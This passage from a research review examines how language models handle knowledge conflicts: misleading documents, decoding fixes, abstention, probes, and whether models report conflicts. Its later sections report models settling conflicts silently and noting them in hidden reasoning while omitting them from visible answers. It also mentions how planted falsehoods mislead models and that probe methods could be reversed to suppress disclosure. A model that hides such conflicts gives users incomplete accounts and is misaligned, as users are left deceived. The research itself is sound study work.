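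Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, address false texts directly. They show that context-aware decoding and several of its successors are versions of one formula:

weight(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*)^(1 − τ) × *p*₁(*y*)^τ

At τ = 0 the model ignores the context, and at τ = 1 it decodes normally. Values in between give the context partial weight, and values above 1 give it more weight than normal decoding does. Context-aware decoding sets τ to 1 + α, which is 2 in the example above. In that example, "Spain" becomes more likely than "Argentina" at about τ = 1.4. A high τ can therefore help when the text is correct but the model underuses it. If the text is false and has already misled the model, a higher τ only strengthens the error, so no fixed value suits both cases.

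Jiang and colleagues therefore choose τ anew at each token. They set it above 1 if the model's top choice has a higher probability with the context than without it, and below 1 otherwise. When a model's parametric answer was right and the text was wrong, this method raised the share of correct answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33%, depending on the model. They report no loss when the text was right. But the models still followed the false text in at least two thirds of the cases where it was wrong and their parametric answer was right. One likely reason is that a well-written falsehood can also make a model confident.

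Developers can instead decide in advance which source to trust. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) steer a model toward either source by adjusting a few attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. When coherent paragraphs supported a false answer, steering the small model Gemma-2b toward its parametric knowledge raised the share of true answers from 0.2% to 73.4%. This gain is much larger than that of Jiang and colleagues, but the experimenters had specified which source was right. All of these methods require access to a model's internal computations or token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

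### Declining to answer

Five of the paper's seven authors also worked on *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, a 2024 paper by Feng, Shi and colleagues on when a model should decline to answer. One of its two methods, COMPETE, creates knowledge conflicts on purpose. After a model answers a question, other models propose different answers and write a passage supporting each. The first model then answers again with each passage in turn added to its prompt. If its answer changes in most cases, the method treats the original answer as too uncertain to give. In the other method, COOPERATE, several models comment on the answer and a judge model decides whether to accept it.

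Feng and colleagues compared the two methods with 11 existing ones, using three models and four datasets. In 9 of the 12 combinations, one of the new methods had the highest accuracy on the questions the model answered. With COMPETE, ChatGPT was right on 94.7% of the questions it answered in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Without it, ChatGPT would have been right on about 70%.

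But the published scores imply that, with COMPETE, ChatGPT answered only about 34% of the questions and declined another 38% that it would have answered correctly. An older method, which has the model answer several times and declines if the answers vary too much, let it answer about 80% of questions with 76.6% accuracy. COMPETE's high rate of declining is unsurprising, because Xie and colleagues found that ChatGPT usually abandoned its own answer after reading a coherent passage that contradicted it. A changed answer may therefore show that the passage was persuasive rather than that the model's knowledge was weak.

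Feng and colleagues point out that a system need not show the user every refusal. In one experiment, the model first tried to answer without documents, and searched for one only if COMPETE rejected its answer. COMPETE then checked the new answer too, and a second rejection suggested that the search had found nothing useful. This procedure reduced the rate of wrong answers by 21% to 57%. The system uses conflicts to decide when to search and whether to accept the result, but it does not show the user the competing answers.

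## Should a model give both answers, and do current models report conflicts?

The third goal, giving the user a distinct answer from each source, reflects Wang and colleagues' view that the user should settle a conflict. Other researchers think the model should often do so, and tests from 2026 suggest that models frequently settle conflicts without telling the user.

### The argument from user choice

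The group's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Neither parametric knowledge nor the context deserves trust in every case.
2. Which of them deserves trust depends on the situation.
3. Users should be able to make informed decisions about what to believe.
4. A model should therefore show users both answers and let them choose.

The paper's ethics statement illustrates the second premise with three cases. The context may be the better source when facts have been updated, parametric knowledge is better when the context may have been tampered with, and matters of opinion may have no single correct answer.

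Wang and colleagues give two more reasons for giving both answers. First, a model is harder to manipulate if it doesn't depend on a single source, because a planted falsehood would appear next to the model's own answer instead of replacing it. This works only if the model can still recall its own answer while reading the falsehood, which GPT-3.5-turbo often failed to do in the group's tests. Second, a model that gives several answers can better reflect the range of opinions on social and political issues.

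The ethics statement also complicates the argument for giving both answers. When a conflict comes from an update or tampering, one answer is better, and a model that recognized the case could give only that one. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the user can judge the situation at least as well as the model. This is plausible for someone who pasted in a match report and knows where it came from, but less so for someone who asks a search assistant a question and never sees the pages it read.

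### Should the response depend on the type of conflict?

The main rival view is that different conflicts call for different responses. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, developed this view for conflicts between sources. They took 458 queries from existing datasets and collected an average of about nine web pages for each. Two annotators labeled the type of conflict among the pages, and a third reviewed the labels. The table shows the response Cattan and colleagues expected for each type, and how often Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it in thinking mode.

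| Type | Queries | Expected response | Standard prompt | Correct type supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | One clear answer without added doubt | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | A combined answer that does not present a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | A neutral summary of the different views | 36.2% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 62 and 5 | The newest figure, or the one correct answer | 74.2% | 80.3% |

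Cattan and colleagues found that 59.4% to 68.3% of responses to a standard prompt were of the expected kind, depending on the model. Supplying the correct conflict type raised this share by an average of 24 percentage points. Some of the improvement was likely because the type also determined how they graded the response. Still, the models could usually write a suitable response when given the type.

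Both views hold that a model should give the user more than one answer on matters of opinion. Models did worst on these questions, often presenting only one opinion or strongly favoring it. The two views also overlap on outdated information. Cattan and colleagues approve of a response that states that 279 people had visited the International Space Station as of March 2024 and adds that an older source gives 258 as of May 2022, so the user sees both figures and can tell which is newer.

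They disagree most about misinformation, where Cattan and colleagues want the model to leave out the false answer. But only 5 of their 458 queries involved misinformation, probably because search engines demote misleading pages, so the study provides little evidence about this case.

Wang and colleagues, whose paper came out before this proposal, could reply that a model must recognize the type of conflict before it can choose the right response. The best model identified the type correctly for only 65.3% of queries. When models had to predict the type themselves before answering, the average gain shrank from 24 points to 9. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, this extra step made responses slightly worse when there was no conflict.

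Recognizing the type of conflict is probably even harder when the conflict is with parametric knowledge. The web pages in this study came with addresses and often with publication dates, which help show that a figure is outdated, but a parametric answer has neither. This reply supports giving both answers when the model cannot identify the type of conflict, but it does not show that the model should always do so.

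The right response also depends on the user's request. Someone who wants a sentence copied from a document does not need the model's own view of the subject. *Task Matters* varies the task while keeping the underlying facts the same. Only two of its five kinds of task call for both answers.

However, models do not always use the source that the task calls for. *Task Matters* reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to answer only from parametric knowledge, it was correct on 89.2% of questions if the accompanying passage agreed with that knowledge. Accuracy fell to 71.8% with an implausible contradictory passage and to 33.7% with a plausible one. A user who receives only one answer may therefore get it from the wrong source, even after specifying which source to use.

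### Do users choose well?

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence on how people respond to contradictions. The researchers asked 308 adults in the United States eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a response to each question from a fictional AI system called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it included an explanation and whether it included links to sources, so that each participant saw all eight combinations once.

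Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

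A visible contradiction thus seems to have made people more skeptical, but most still gave the wrong answer, even though guessing would have been 50% accurate. But the questions were deliberately difficult. Fewer than half of the participants in a pilot study had answered each one correctly without help, so many people probably started with the wrong belief.

The researchers did not create the inconsistencies, so other features of those three questions may explain part of the difference. None of the correct answers had an inconsistent explanation, so the study cannot show whether contradictions also lead people to reject correct answers. Participants also had to spot the contradictions themselves. A model that met the group's third goal would point them out and label each answer with its source, which might help users more.

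But labels alone may not lead users to investigate. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong and provided links, accuracy was 37.0% if participants clicked at least one and 24.2% if they didn't, although people who click may simply be more careful. In written comments, 45 participants said they went against Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. This worked well in the experiment because the sources were mostly accurate, but it would mislead a user whose source contained a planted falsehood.

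These results give only limited support to the argument from user choice. Telling people about a conflict may help them avoid some errors, but it does not ensure that they choose correctly. The group could answer that users have a right to see a disagreement even if they sometimes judge it badly, which is a moral claim that accuracy figures cannot settle.

### Do models report conflicts without being asked?

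Users can choose between two answers only if the model's response shows that there are two. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) credit Wang and colleagues with studying more than which source a model follows, but object that the 2023 tests did not measure whether models report conflicts without being prompted.

Their own study, from November 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the results may not describe the best current systems. The researchers selected 86 exam questions in psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote a document supporting a wrong answer to each question, in the style of a social media post, an encyclopedia entry or a scientific article. The 2023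 test had instead used crude word substitutions.

In the first experiment, which also used questions from two older datasets, models read a false document, answered a multiple-choice question and justified their choice in two to four sentences. Another model judged whether the justification pointed out the conflict. Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses pointed it out. GPT-5.4 did so most often. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 scores because the models, documents and instructions were different.

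Some models also noted the conflict in their reasoning, the working text they generate before the answer, but left it out of the justification. This was common for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Chat services often hide the reasoning, so a user might never learn of the conflict. Claude Sonnet 5, however, mentioned conflicts more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

All five models were more likely to keep the correct answer when they reported the conflict, although this does not show that reporting it was the cause. Gemini and Qwen sometimes reported a conflict and then adopted the false answer. Luo and colleagues regard this as a failure to resolve the conflict. By Wang and colleagues' standards, it is better than adopting the false answer silently, because the user has been warned.

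The second experiment placed the false documents in realistic requests, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often than the other models did, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim. The models reported conflicts about equally often whether the stakes were high or low.

The plausibility of the document mattered much more. Models reported nearly all conflicts when the false evidence was least plausible, but only about 25% when it was most plausible. So they were least likely to warn users about the falsehoods that users would also find hardest to spot. The plausibility ratings came from the tested models rather than human experts, so people might rank the documents differently. But the GPT-5.2 results in *Task Matters* also show that plausible falsehoods do more harm than implausible ones.

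### Does it help to ask for caution?

Luo and colleagues gave the models a single request per conversation, with no general instructions about how to behave. A developer might hope to fix the problem by adding a standing instruction to mention conflicts. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy for conflicts between sources. Each model wrote 100 three-paragraph reports per prompt, each based on documents that disagreed about a controversial question.

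They then split each report into claims and compared every claim with every document. A claim counted as conflicted if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it. Qualifying a claim suitably can avoid such a conflict. For example, some documents may contradict the claim that everyone should be vaccinated, but not the claim that most people should be, except those with certain allergies.

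With a basic prompt, 51% of claims were conflicted for GPT-5.4-Mini, 53% for the smaller GPT-5.4-Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Detailed rules about hedging, naming sources and noting disagreements changed these figures to 50%, 51% and 56%.

The instructions may have helped more than these scores suggest. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model following them may write that one source reports X and another reports Y. The scoring method can split this into two claims, each contradicted by some document, even though the report as a whole is balanced. The same would apply to an answer in the form Wang and colleagues want. The scores therefore show that the instructions did little to make individual claims more qualified, but they are weaker evidence that the reports left out the disagreement.

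Telling a model about specific conflicts was somewhat more effective. In another experiment, models used search results to answer questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The researchers then showed each model the conflicts that the scoring method had found and asked it to answer again. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 86.8% when the model was given a general instruction to weigh the evidence. GPT-4.1-mini gained only about one point.

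### Do models detect conflicts that they do not report?

A model might fail to report a conflict because it did not detect one, or because it detected one and left it out. Luo and colleagues' finding of omissions from visible justifications shows that the second sometimes happens. In an analogous study of conflicting instructions, *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles at once, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly, the models acknowledged in 72% of responses that the roles were incompatible, but they explicitly mentioned this in only 22% of responses to ordinary tasks. These figures do not measure knowledge conflicts, because no document in the study contradicted the models' knowledge.

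Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect whether a prompt contains a conflict from the numbers a model computes internally while reading it. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) did this for conflicts with parametric knowledge in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. Like Wang and colleagues, they wanted to alert users and let them decide, but they objected that prompting a model to check a text sentence by sentence is slow. A probe needs very little extra computation and can detect the conflict before the model starts to answer.

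Zhao and colleagues' probe detected conflicts in Llama3-8B with about 90% accuracy. The sign of a conflict was clearest around the 14th of the layers through which the model processes text. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would follow the text or its parametric knowledge, improved until the 16th layer. They think this suggests that the model detects the conflict before it selects a source. However, their main experiment used passages with swapped names, so the probe may have responded partly to awkward wording in the edited text.

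Yang and colleagues found similar signs for conflicts between sources in September 2026. They compared conflicting and consistent versions of the same material in Llama-3.1-8B and repeated the analysis on GPT-OSS-20B. For most types of conflict, their probes reached an AUC above 0.85, meaning that they scored a randomly chosen conflicting input higher than a randomly chosen consistent one more than 85% of the time. Yet the models favored whichever text came first. When Llama-3.1-8B summarized documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on its summary.

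A successful probe shows that a model contains information about a conflict, but not that the model uses it when writing an answer. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) examined this gap for pairs of conflicting documents. The researchers could read from a model's internal activity which document it would follow, and change its choice by altering that activity. The signal for telling the user about the disagreement was weaker, appeared in later layers and was only partly controllable. The researchers suggest that a system could flag an answer when the model has strongly committed to one document without mentioning the other. They also warn that someone could reverse the method to make a model disclose fewer conflicts.
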